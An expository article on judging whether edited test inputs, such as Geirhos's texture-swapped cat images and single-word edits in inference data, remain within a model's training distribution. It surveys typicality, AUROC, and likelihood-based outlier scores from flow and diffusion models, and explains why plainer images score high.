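# Measuring whether edited test inputs remain within the training distribution

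## What it means for an edited input to be within the training distribution

Input editing is a way to find out which features of an input a trained machine-learning model relies on. A researcher changes part of a natural test input (the original), such as a word or a texture, and compares the model's outputs on the two versions. If the outputs differ, the researcher concludes that the changed feature mattered.

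That conclusion assumes that the edited input is within the training distribution. A model learns its behaviour from training examples, which statisticians treat as draws from this probability distribution. Some edits produce inputs that the distribution would almost never yield, and the model's response to such an input may reflect how unusual the input is more than the effect of the edited feature. Researchers therefore compute scores meant to measure how far an edited input is from the training distribution. Many of these scores come from work on detecting outliers.

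### Two edited inputs and the doubt they share

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. They used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image and repaints it with the textures of another, to give a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. They ran the edited image through ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network assigned 71.1% probability to "tabby cat" for the original photograph. For the edited one, it assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan". A patch of elephant skin alone produced the same three classes in the same order.

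Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such images. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 77.9% of ResNet-50's matched the texture, while 95.9% of the human participants' matched the shape. The participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds.

The other example is an edit to a single word. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives a premise about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking", or "two" to "three", makes the hypothesis contradict the premise. Sentiment researchers make the same kind of edit to film reviews. For example, *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape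 and colleagues, 2022) changes "worst movie" to "best movie".

If the model's answer changes after one of these edits, either the edited feature mattered or the input was unfamiliar and the model responded more or less arbitrarily. Geirhos and colleagues had also tried silhouettes and edge drawings, and they warned that networks cope badly with such a large change in image statistics. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that they turned to style transfer because it kept more of the statistics of natural images.

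An image repainted in a different style may not keep enough of the properties of the training images to be within their distribution. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. An ordinary ResNet-50 put the right class among its five best guesses for 92.9% of normal test photographs and 16.4% of the repainted ones. The drop could occur because the network depends on texture or because it had never seen anything like the repainted images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) also notes that the "texture" in these images includes colour and bits of local shape, so even an effect that isn't due to unfamiliarity might not be due to texture.

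Edits easily produce unusual inputs, mostly because features tend to occur together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that assign credit to input features, contrasts two ways to fill in a feature that the researcher has removed. Marginal replacement takes a value from a reference distribution regardless of what else the input contains, while conditional replacement takes a value that fits the remaining features. The two agree only when features are independent, and cat outlines and cat fur are strongly dependent. Replacing the fur with hide therefore makes the image off-manifold, meaning that it falls outside the thin region of input space that natural photographs occupy.

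Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual way of stating the doubt is slightly wrong. For a single trained model, they point out, replacing some features clearly caused the change in output. The doubt is about whether that change shows what the model learned from its data, as people expect it to. Suppose someone trains BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of single words, and then tests a word's importance by replacing it with a special "mask" token. The mask never occurred in that training, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and on settings the designers chose. A drop in confidence therefore carries little information about what the model learned.

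### Four questions inside one phrase

"In-distribution" can mean at least four things, and one input can satisfy some of them and fail the rest.

In the strictest sense, an edited input is within the training distribution if it lies in the support, the set of inputs that the distribution could produce at all. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) accordingly defines an outlier as an input that could not come from the distribution. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because nobody can list the support of "photographs on the internet", which may well include a photomontage of a cat in elephant hide.

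Density is a matter of degree. It measures the probability per unit of volume around an input, and a generative model (one that learns to assign probabilities to inputs) can estimate it. A region with no training examples does not necessarily have low density, as Zhang and Wischik (2022) warn in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. Density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, gives the example of an exponential distribution with rate 1, where small values of x have the highest density. Rewriting each value as y = e^(−x) gives every value of y the same density, although the data have not changed. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that because of this dependence on coordinates, even a perfect density estimate would have the same problem.

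An input is typical of a distribution if it resembles what one gets by sampling from it. Typicality is usually defined as having a negative log-probability close to the distribution's entropy, which is the average negative log-probability over all draws. Information theorists framed this for long sequences of draws, and *SCOPED* (2025), which presents a detector built on diffusion models, applies it to single high-dimensional inputs.

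An image can be in a distribution's support, and even have the highest density, without being typical. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an all-grey image under a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on uniform grey. Suppose the images are 32 by 32 pixels in colour, so that each has d = 3,072 values, and each value varies independently with standard deviation σ. Nearly all samples then lie in a shell about σ√d from the centre, here about 55σ. The density at the centre is about e^(d/2) times the density in that shell, or e^1536, which is roughly a 1 followed by 667 zeros. But practically no sample is close to uniform grey, because the region near the centre has almost no volume compared with the shell.

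Typicality can also fail to identify unrealistic inputs. Theis points out that every sequence of ten fair coin tosses has probability 1 in 1,024, so ten heads in a row is exactly as typical as any mixed sequence. He concludes that typicality may be necessary for realism but cannot be sufficient.

The fourth notion is whether the input looks natural to a person. A person would not mistake the grey image for a photograph, but people's judgements do not always agree with the other three notions either. Geirhos's participants easily identified the elephant-skinned cat as a cat, which shows that they recognised it, not that they would think it a real animal. Readers can also spot some faulty text edits at once. When Dixit and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 turn a hostile film review into a favourable one, the new version still mentioned "high class torture". *Lossy Compression, Realism,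 and Coordination* (2026) observes that much of the theory defines realism for a collection of outputs and not for a single one, whereas people judge one image at a time.

A grammatical sentence on a rare subject fails in the opposite way to the grey image. Any reader would accept "The lichenologist relabelled both specimens before lunch," and a large collection of text could certainly contain it, but its probability is tiny. According to *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), the probability of a grammatical string depends mainly on how likely its message is, while an ungrammatical string gets most of its probability from the nearest grammatical one. A garbled sentence about the weather can therefore be more probable than a grammatical one about lichens. Whether the lichen sentence counts as typical depends on how wide a band we allow around the average.

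None of the four questions is about where the input came from. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, define out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as finding points that come from a different distribution. By that definition, every edited input is OOD, because it came from an editor. The useful question is whether the input could pass for a draw from the training distribution. Theis notes that probability and typicality do not quite answer this question. Both describe the input on the assumption that it came from the training distribution, which is what is in doubt.

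### Far from the data, or unfamiliar to the model

An input can be unlike all the training data and still produce ordinary activity inside the model. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, which had not appeared in training. The network's internal representations of the dogs fell among those of the cats, because nothing in the task had rewarded telling the two apart. Conversely, some photographs from the training distribution are ambiguous and leave a classifier unsure of the label.

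Some cases fall in between. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports an experiment with rangoli (decorative floor patterns from India) and microscope images, neither of which is an ImageNet class. The training images probably contained similar visual features, but the networks' internal activations varied much more among images of each of these concepts than among images of a familiar class, and their predictions were spread across many unrelated labels.

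An editing experiment is meant to reveal what the model learned, so an input's unfamiliarity to the model is closer to the worry that Hase and colleagues describe. But a score computed from the model's activations will miss any novelty that the model never learned to represent, as with the dogs. A score computed from the data alone may instead flag inputs that the model handles with features it learned.

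Either way, whether an edited input is within the distribution depends on the training set. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on the repainted version of ImageNet, and its share of shape answers on the conflicting images rose from 22% to 81%. Images of objects with borrowed textures resemble that network's training data.

### Which distribution a language model was trained on

The relevant training data is much harder to identify for a language model than for an ImageNet classifier, because developers train language models in stages. They first pretrain a model on a huge mixture of text, then fine-tune it on something narrower. For a chatbot, they also add conversations in a fixed format, with special markers between the turns. When a model has been fine-tuned, Hase and colleagues measure novelty against the fine-tuning data. That convention is sensible, but it doesn't fully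 settle which inputs are within the training distribution.

Joshi and He used RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on general text, and fine-tuned it on pairs of premises and hypotheses. The edited hypothesis about the three children is ordinary English, so it should be within the distribution of the pretraining text. For the fine-tuning data, the whole pair has to be compared, and the edit looks reasonable there too. Dixit and colleagues describe how annotators for MNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, wrote for each premise one hypothesis that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. If a chatbot were given the same edited sentence without turn markers, the words would be just as familiar, but the format would match its pretraining text and not the conversations it was trained on afterwards.

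The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists changes of language, subject area and task, and unfamiliar vocabulary, style and structure, among the shifts that harm language models. An edit can change one of these and leave most of the others alone. Since developers often keep their training text private, a researcher usually has to choose a stand-in corpus. "In-distribution" then means "similar to that corpus", so the report of the experiment should name the corpus.

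### Scores, reference sets, thresholds and AUROC

An OOD score is a number meant to rise as an input departs from the training distribution. The score means little by itself, so the researcher also computes it for a reference set of natural examples from the same source as the training data but held out from training. A model may fit its own training examples too closely, so Nalisnick and colleagues use held-out data to set the threshold, the score above which an input is flagged.

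In a toy example, five reference photographs score 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.9, and four edited ones score 2.5, 3.2, 3.6 and 4.4. With a threshold of 3.5, the check flags two of the four edited photographs and one of the five reference photographs, a false alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 4.0 removes the false alarm but leaves only one edited photograph flagged.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the comparison without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. The toy case has 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of a reference photograph and an edited one. The four edited images score higher in 2, 4, 4 and 5 of their five comparisons, 15 in all, so the AUROC is 15/20 = 0.75. A score that ranks at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Values well below 0.5 mean that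 the ranking is reversed, sometimes only because the score has the wrong sign. Log-likelihood, for instance, is high for familiar inputs, so it has to be negated first. When Li and colleagues tried to pick out their dogs by distance in the network's internal representation, the AUROC was 0.537.

The AUROC depends heavily on which outliers one chooses. Yoon and colleagues tested a detector, also based on distances between internal activations, that separated small photographs of objects from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.993. When they used an image generator to search for new house-number pictures that the detector would wrongly pass, the AUROC on those pictures fell to 0.169. Researchers in this literature also know which inputs are outliers, so they can use AUROC to grade the detector. In an editing experiment, the researcher doesn't yet know whether the edited inputs are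 outliers, so an AUROC near 0.5 could mean that the edits are unremarkable or that the score cannot detect what is wrong with them. Testing the score first on inputs that are certainly strange helps to distinguish these two cases.

An edited input can also be compared with its original. If an edited sentence about lichens scores as very unusual, its original probably did too, and subtracting one score from the other (the paired difference) removes much of the subject matter's effect on the score. Some of that effect remains, because an edit like "eating" to "drinking" changes the message as well as the wording.

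The researcher first chooses a score that fits the specific doubt. If the worry is that ResNet-50 has never seen hide on a cat's outline, for example, the score could be based on the network's activations. The researcher then computes the score for the edited images, their originals and the reference set, and fixes the threshold on the reference photographs before looking at the edited images' scores. The last step is to return to the original question of whether unfamiliarity changed the conclusion. For the cat images, one way to find out is to check whether ResNet-50 still classifies by texture on the edited images that score like ordinary photographs.

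## Scoring edited images by likelihood, and why outliers can score high

A natural first score for an edited image is the density of the training distribution at that image. To estimate it, researchers train a generative model on the classifier's training images, or on a substitute set, and compute the density that the model assigns to the edited image. This density is the image's likelihood, and researchers usually work with its logarithm. An unusual image should have a low likelihood. Christopher Bishop proposed a check of this kind for neural networks in 1994, but good density models for images came much later.

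A likelihood check flags images that are noisier than the training data but passes many that are plainer, such as blurred or nearly blank ones. This is a problem for editing experiments, because masking or removing something often makes an image plainer.

### How a flow model computes a likelihood

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A normalizing flow is a generative model that converts this list, through a chain of reversible steps, into another list of the same length, the latent code. The model scores the latent code under a fixed distribution, usually a standard bell curve, whose density is a simple formula. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image itself:

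log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

Here x is the image, f is the whole chain of steps, and p_Z is the bell-curve density of latent codes. The Jacobian ∂f/∂x is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Its determinant is the factor by which f expands a tiny volume around x. If f expands the neighbourhood of an image, that neighbourhood covers more of the latent space and more of its probability, so the image's density is higher. The second term of the formula is called the log-determinant or volume term. Training adjusts f to maximise the average sum of the two terms over the training images.

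For an arbitrary f, computing the determinant of a table with 3,072 rows and columns would be slow. Flow models therefore use steps whose determinant is easy to compute, such as the affine coupling layer. This layer splits the numbers into two halves and leaves one half unchanged. Neural networks take the unchanged half as input and produce a scale s and a shift t for each number in the other half. The layer multiplies each of those numbers by e^s and adds t. The step is reversible because s and t can be recomputed from the unchanged half, and its log-determinant is the sum of the s values. Reordering the numbers between layers ensures that every number eventually changes.

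A toy image consists of two numbers, 1 and 2. The layer leaves the 1 unchanged, and the networks use it to produce, say, a multiplier of 0.5 and a shift of −0.6. The 2 becomes 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the latent code is (1, 0.4), which has density 0.089 under a two-dimensional standard bell curve. The layer halved distances along one axis, so the image has half that density, 0.045.

To compare images of different sizes, researchers convert the density to bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. The toy image gets 4.49/2 = 2.24, and a lower score means a more likely image. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a density at a single point is not a probability. During training, researchers therefore add random noise that spreads each whole number over an interval. The average log-density of the noisy image is then a lower bound on the log-probability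 of the original whole numbers. With intervals of width 1, bits per dimension approximates the number of bits needed to store each value using the model. A model that treated all 256 values as equally likely would need 8 bits per value.

Besides flows, the models that can score an image include autoregressive models and variational autoencoders, according to *Color Visual Illusions* (2020), which used a flow to study why people misperceive colours. An autoregressive model predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and the image's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of those predictions. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a random code and reconstructs the image from that code. Computing its exact likelihood would require averaging over all possible codes, so researchers use a bound or an estimate instead. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing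 noise step by step, became prominent later. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) explains that a deterministic path from noise to image allows an unbiased estimate of the likelihood, whereas models with random steps generally require lower bounds.

### House numbers that outscored the training photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether likelihood can identify images from a foreign source. They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), then scored held-out CIFAR-10 images and images from SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They repeated the test with a model trained on FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes), using MNIST (handwritten digits) as the foreign source.

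| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | uniform grey | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | random noise | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST test pictures | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| FashionMNIST | uniform black | 0.339 |
| FashionMNIST | random noise | 8.686 |

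The model needed 1.075 fewer bits per dimension for the house numbers than for photographs from CIFAR-10, the collection it had learned. Over 3,072 values, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The model could in principle compress a CIFAR-10 photograph to about 1,330 bytes and a house number to about 920. The density it assigned to the house numbers was, on (geometric) average, about 2^3300 times as high. A threshold on likelihood would have accepted the house numbers and the uniform grey image, and rejected only the noise.

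Histograms showed that the whole set of SVHN house numbers had shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images did not cause the gap. Glow models trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) and on ImageNet also gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than images from their own datasets. The ImageNet model also scored CIFAR-10 images higher than ImageNet images, by a smaller margin.

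The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers, and a model trained on digits gave clothes lower likelihoods than digits. Testing only those pairings would suggest that the score works, which is a good reason to test it on images simpler than the training data as well as on more complicated ones.

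Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for the cause of the reversal. It also occurred in an autoregressive model (PixelCNN) and a variational autoencoder, so the flow architecture did not cause it. Overtraining did not cause it either, because the house numbers scored better throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models hardly changed the gap.

The likelihood has two terms, a latent term and a volume term. The latent term was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, roughly as intended, but the volume term was clearly higher for house numbers and outweighed it. To test whether the volume term was the cause, Nalisnick and colleagues removed the scaling from the coupling layers and kept only the shifts, which makes the volume term identical for every image. The house numbers still scored higher than the training photographs, so the volume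 term can't be the whole explanation.

### Why plainer images get higher likelihoods

To see the basic mechanism, suppose a model's density for one pixel value is a standard bell curve. Values drawn from that curve have an average log-density of −1.42 (in natural logarithms). Values drawn from a curve with the same centre and half the standard deviation average −1.04, because they stay closer to the peak. Over 3,072 independent values, the narrower set scores about 1,660 bits higher in total.

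For the constant-volume version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result. They approximated the model's log-density around the average image by a quadratic function. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average images, so the linear part of the approximation roughly cancels when one collection is compared with the other. What remains is the curvature of the log-density multiplied by the difference in pixel variance. The variances, summed over all pixel positions for each of the three colour channels, were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The predicted advantage of the house numbers in average log-likelihood is

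(1 / 2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

where σ² is the variance of the latent bell curve and the α values come from the network's weights. Squares can't be negative, so house numbers come out ahead whatever the weights are, apart from degenerate cases. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The explanation also predicts that moving pixel values towards the mid-grey value of 128 should raise the likelihood, and it did so for both collections.

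Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, object that it treats the model's whole distribution as a single bell curve. Real datasets contain clusters, such as trousers and sneakers, and a model that has to map several clusters onto one bell curve may put density in the gaps between them. When they trained a flow on two separate clusters of points, outliers placed between the clusters had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far from the −3.25 of ordinary points. Replacing the single latent bell curve with a mixture of two lowered the outliers' average to −40.11.

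The same replacement helped with images. With a Glow model trained only on FashionMNIST's trousers and sneakers, the average negative log-likelihood of handwritten digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680. But Kamoi and Kobayashi had to assign images to clusters before training, and they used small subsets of the data because the full collections would have required many clusters. Models with a single bell curve also gave digits high likelihoods when trained on trousers alone, so clustering doesn't fully explain why outliers score high. For someone scoring edits, this means a fairly technical choice inside the model can change an outlier's score by more than a thousand units.

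### Blur and cartoons in diffusion models

These experiments used small images and models that are now old. Diffusion models generate far more convincing pictures. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for the images to which these models assign the highest density.

A diffusion model learns which small change to a noisy image would most increase its probability density. To compute an image's likelihood, one can follow a deterministic path from the image to pure noise and add up how much the path stretches or squeezes the surrounding space, using a continuous version of the change-of-variables formula. Ordinary sampling essentially never produces the images with the highest density, for the same reason that it never produces a uniform grey one. To reach such images, Karczewski and colleagues ran the usual sampler to an intermediate noise level and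 then moved to an approximation of the densest clean image compatible with the noisy one.

Switching at a high noise level produced a nearly blank image. Switching at moderate levels produced what looked like a cartoon drawing, and at low levels a blurred photograph. The training collections contained no cartoons. For a model of 256-pixel face photographs (FFHQ), ordinary samples averaged 1.01 bits per dimension and one set of these high-density images averaged −4.01. The value can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. The average fell from 0.77 to −1.15 for a model of church photographs and from 3.16 to −2.74 for a model of 64-pixel ImageNet images.

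Their blur experiment is more relevant to editing because every altered image had its own original. They blurred 192 test photographs of faces at seven strengths, from no blur to a level that should leave little more than a smear, which gave 1,344 images. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more.

They then compared each image's likelihood with the size of its PNG file. PNG is a lossless format, so its files are smaller when neighbouring pixels are easier to predict from one another. Across the 1,344 images, smaller files went with higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%. That figure probably overstates the correlation among ordinary photographs, because the set deliberately ranged from sharp faces to smears and so had an unusually wide spread of file sizes. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025), in *Devil is in the Details*, repeated the comparison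 on a larger model of 512-pixel ImageNet images and found a correlation of at most 84%, which they reached when they measured the density of a partly noised version of the image. That is still high enough that ranking images by likelihood largely means ranking them by how much detail they contain.

Karczewski and colleagues explain the link through local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways an image could vary while still looking like data. A photograph of gravel can vary in many more ways than a cartoon, because every pebble could have been slightly different. The model has to spread its probability over all these variants, so each one gets a lower density.

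Their 2025 paper reports that the relationship also holds among ordinary samples, where higher-likelihood images are smoother and lower-likelihood images have more texture. Likelihood also depends on subject matter. Images in the ImageNet classes "fox" and "whistle" had markedly different likelihoods. If a researcher compares edited photographs of foxes with a reference set drawn from all classes, some of the difference in likelihood will come from the subject matter.

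### Whether a perfect density model would help

The failures described so far could all be faults in the models. But density also depends on the coordinates, and Le Lan and Dinh work out how much of a problem this is when the model is perfect.

A standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) can be transformed into a uniform one, as with Theis's exponential distribution. Its density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3, so a density check would flag 3 as the outlier because its density is about 90 times lower. Replacing each x with u = Φ(x), the fraction of the distribution that lies below x, turns 0 into 0.5 and 3 into 0.99865. The change-of-variables formula divides the old density at x by the slope of Φ at x, which equals that density, so both values now have density 1.

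An image has many values, but the same construction works if one transforms the first value, then the second given the first, and so on. Le Lan and Dinh also prove two stronger results. First, for nearly any ranking of inputs, there is a reversible change of coordinates in which density reproduces that ranking. It stretches space around each point by the ratio of the point's current density to the desired one. Second, there is a change of coordinates that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen outlier. Knowing that the data follow a standard bell curve in some representation therefore isn't enough to tell which inputs are outliers.

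The proofs assume continuous inputs, a density above zero everywhere in the input region, and a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two possible inputs stays inside it. The argument also depends on Le Lan and Dinh's non-mathematical premise that whether something is an anomaly is a fact about the thing itself, so a reversible change in its description should not change whether it counts as one.

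One can accept the mathematics and still argue that pixels are a reasonable choice of coordinates. Nobody stores photographs in a format designed to flatten their distribution, and building one would require already knowing the distribution. Pixels are also what the classifier receives. Le Lan and Dinh agree that people rarely tamper with inputs to defeat density methods, but they respond that pixel values already result from transformations nobody chose with outliers in mind, such as tuning camera sensors and shrinking images to a standard size.

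Brightness encoding shows how much such a choice can matter. Suppose one format stores light intensity x on a scale from 0 to 1 and another stores its square root, as ordinary image files roughly do. Converting to the second format multiplies the density at x by 2√x. If an edit brightens a value from 0.04 to 0.64, the factor rises from 0.4 to 1.6, so the edit scores 2 bits per value higher in the square-root format. If every value in a patch of 32 by 32 colour pixels is brightened this way, the difference is about 6,100 bits, and subtracting the original's score does not remove it. A simple rescaling, such as dividing every value by 255, does cancel in the subtraction because it shifts all images' scores equally.

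Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in which the coordinates are plain pixel values. They generate 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them in various shades of black. About one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out when the pixels are arranged as a picture. But the black shades occupy a thousand times the volume of the white ones, so the two groups have the same density, and a density threshold flags only the dark grey pixels.

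Another defense of pixel likelihoods is that digital images consist of whole numbers, so relabeling an exact bitmap doesn't change its probability. Le Lan and Dinh accept this but reply that the probability then depends on how someone chose to round and group the possible inputs. For images in one fixed format, their argument seems to show only that a likelihood ranking depends on a convention, not that the ranking is meaningless. Fixing the convention still doesn't make the score reliable, because the house numbers and the blurred faces scored high in ordinary pixel coordinates.

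A rival explanation is that the high scores come from estimation error in the models. Le Lan and Dinh discuss concurrent work that assumes the two collections share no possible images, in which case a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers zero density. They reply that even slight random noise would make the two distributions overlap. But the density at a house number could be above zero and still be minute, so a perfect model might well separate the two collections. Blurred photographs are a harder case, since a large collection probably includes some out-of-focus pictures and a perfect model might assign them very high densities.

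### Likelihood applied to an edited image

Most of this evidence compares whole collections of images, so applying it to an edit requires some inference. The closest results come from greying and blurring entire images, both of which raised the likelihood. Karczewski and colleagues also mention that Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2024) observed a flow-based model assigning a higher likelihood to an image after a grey patch was inserted. Other edits that remove detail probably have the same effect, such as painting over an object with smooth background, masking a region with its average colour, or softening the seam around a pasted object. The edited image would then pass a likelihood check more easily than the original, even if it looked odd.

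Edits that add detail should lower the likelihood. Geirhos's cat with elephant skin might gain or lose likelihood, depending mostly on whether the wrinkles are harder to predict than the fur they replaced. Neither outcome would show whether the classifier had been trained on anything like it. A high number of bits per dimension is therefore a reason to look more closely at an edited image, but a low number doesn't show that the image is within the training distribution. Researchers have tried to fix the score by subtracting an estimate of the image's complexity, or by flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

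Local edits are also hard to detect because the score is averaged over the whole image. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels makes up 2% of an image of 224 by 224. If an edit adds one bit per dimension inside the patch, about the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and leaves the score of everything else unchanged, the whole-image score rises by only 0.02. Ordinary samples from the face model of Karczewski and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.41 bits per dimension, and those from the ImageNet model had one of 0.81. The image sizes differ, so the comparison is rough, but a shift of 0.02 would be too small to detect against that much variation. Even blanking the patch would probably change the score little. If the patch's score fell from 3.464 to 0.589, the scores of an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph and a uniform grey image, the whole-image score would fall by only about 0.06.

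The paired difference does much better here because the rest of the image is the same in both versions. In the first case, the total log-likelihood changes by 3,072 bits, which makes the edit detectable, but the sign of the difference may still depend more on whether the edit removed or added detail than on how strange the result is. A researcher can test for this by making a harmless edit of the same size, such as slightly blurring a patch of background, and checking how much the score changes.

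Another option is to score only the edited region. An autoregressive model makes this straightforward because its log-likelihood is a sum over pixel values in a fixed order. The terms for pixels before the patch are identical in the original and edited images, so the paired difference comes entirely from the patch and the pixels after it. A model can also be trained on small patches. *Color Visual Illusions* trained a Glow-type flow on patches of natural scenes for a different purpose, to score synthetic patches that represent illusions. A patch model's score would be more sensitive to a local change but would not account for the surroundings. It could give a high likelihood to a square of elephant skin pasted onto a cat, because the square looks ordinary on its own.

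## Likelihood scores corrected for known failures

A check that flags only low likelihoods will pass a blurred or nearly blank image. Most corrections compare the likelihood with another number, such as its average on the training data or the size of the compressed image file. Newer detectors use the intermediate results of a flow or diffusion model instead.

### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

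Suppose again that an image's 3,072 values follow independent bell curves, now centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. The centre is the densest point, but nearly all samples lie about 55 from it. The log-density at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2. Across samples, r² has mean 3,072 and standard deviation √(2 × 3,072), or about 78, so the log-density averages 1,536 nats below its value at the centre, with a standard deviation of only 39 (a nat is the unit of log-probability in natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The centre's log-density is therefore about 39 standard deviations above the average. A check that rejects only low log-densities accepts the centre, while a check that rejects values far from the average in either direction rejects it.

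Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test in their 2019 paper. For a batch of M inputs, the statistic is

ε̂ = | −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − Ĥ |

where p is the generative model's density and Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images, which serves as an estimate of the entropy. For a single point in the bell-curve example, ε̂ is ½ |3,072 − r²|, so the centre scores 1,536 and a point at distance √3,072 scores 0. To set the threshold, they draw 50 batches of M held-out images with replacement, compute ε̂ for each, and take the 99th percentile. The theory suggests estimating the entropy from images that the model generates. But when they did this with a Glow model trained on clothes, the test flagged no batches of 10 or 25 pictures of letters. The version based on training images flagged 69% of the batches of 10 and all the batches of 25.

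With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of images of house numbers and every batch of ten, with a false alarm rate of 1%. With Glow trained on ImageNet, the test flagged only 2% of pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, 20% of batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25.

Larger batches make the test more sensitive, because averaging the log-likelihoods of M images shrinks the random spread by a factor of √M but leaves the gap between the two collections unchanged. Suppose that outliers' log-likelihoods average 1.5 standard deviations above those of normal images and have the same spread. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the test would flag 14% of single outliers, 32% of pairs and 98% of batches of ten. If a researcher has made 200 edited images by one procedure, pooling them therefore gives a sensitive test of the procedure, though not of any particular image. If half of the edits remove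 detail and half add it, however, their shifts in log-likelihood can cancel in the average.

Larger batches don't help when the two collections have the same average likelihood. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR-10 photographs peaked at nearly the same value. With an autoregressive model trained on clothes, about 99% of the batches of letters passed at every batch size.

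*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) scored single images by how far their log-likelihood was from the average. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.845, but the AUROC for celebrity faces was 0.458, slightly worse than chance. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) found that the images with the highest typicality scores were mostly simple pictures from CIFAR-10 itself. CIFAR-10 contains both very plain and very detailed images, and their log-likelihoods are further from the average than those of most house numbers.

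A comparison of AUROCs by Serrà and colleagues makes the batch test look worse than it is. It lists a value of 0.420 for house numbers, which would be worse than guessing if it were an AUROC. But the figure matches the 42% of pairs that the test flagged at a 1% false alarm rate, which is a respectable result.

The test also can't distinguish between inputs with the same density. In the bell-curve example, a point whose 3,072 values all equal 1 has r² = 3,072, so ε̂ is 0, which is as typical as possible by this measure. But random sampling would practically never produce such a point.

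### Subtracting the size of a compressed file

Serrà and colleagues argue that an image's complexity accounts for most of the variation in likelihood. To test this, they took random-noise images and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the blocks grew. Across their twelve collections, Glow's log-likelihood and PNG file size had a correlation of −0.94.

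Their corrected score is

S(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where d is the number of values in the image and L(x) is the size of the losslessly compressed image in bits, divided by d. A higher S means a more suspicious image. Suppose that smoothing part of a photograph saves the model 3,000 bits and the compressor 3,600. The likelihood alone now makes the image look more ordinary than its original, but d × S has risen by 600 bits.

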